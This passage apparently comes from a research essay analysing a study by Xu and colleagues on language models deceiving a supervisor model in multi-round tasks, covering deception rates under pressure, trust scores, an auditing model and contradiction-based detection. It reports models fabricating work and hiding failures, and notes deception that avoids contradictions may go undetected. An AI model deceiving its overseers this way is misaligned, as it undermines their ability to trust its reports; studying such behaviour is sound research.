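The correlation doesn't show that deception grows as an interaction continues. A weaker model produces work the supervisor rejects, which adds rounds, and it may also have more failures to hide. Xu and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. Deception could also lengthen the runs if the supervisor noticed it and sent the work back.

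Models that deceived more often earned less of the supervisor's trust, with a correlation of about −0.80 across the 11 models, calculated from the reported averages. A successful deceiver should have kept that trust, so a high deception rate is not a sign of skill at deceiving. Two models with similar deception rates could also earn very different levels of trust. On a scale from −1 to 1, DeepSeek V3's trust score averaged −0.90, while gpt-oss-120b, which deceived in 76 percent of rounds, averaged −0.18. The supervisor may have missed more of gpt-oss-120b's deceptions or valued the rest of its work more.

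Xu and colleagues held each model fixed and varied only the type of event and the amount of pressure. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21 percent under low pressure to 48 percent under critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose from 46 to 65 percent, then fell to 51 percent at the highest level, where it tended to respond with statements about honesty and reliability. Pressure changes a model's reasons for deceiving, but it doesn't deepen the model's beliefs or give it a plan or a record.

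The auditing model flagged 7.1 percent more cases when it could read the whole run than when it saw only the step after each event, so the full record revealed some deceptions that a single round did not. In some runs, a small departure from the instructions grew into fabrication over several rounds. This escalation could equally come from a long-term plan or from a series of separate decisions, each made to cover for the last. An error late in a run could also have causes other than inconsistency, since Sobotka and colleagues found that models' beliefs respond less to new evidence as a game goes on.

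The auditing model checked for contradictions between rounds as signs of deception but did not score them separately. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) similarly uses inconsistent answers to detect deception. This is a reasonable test of honesty, but it obscures how well a model deceives. A low deception rate could mean either that the model rarely lied or that it lied without contradicting itself.
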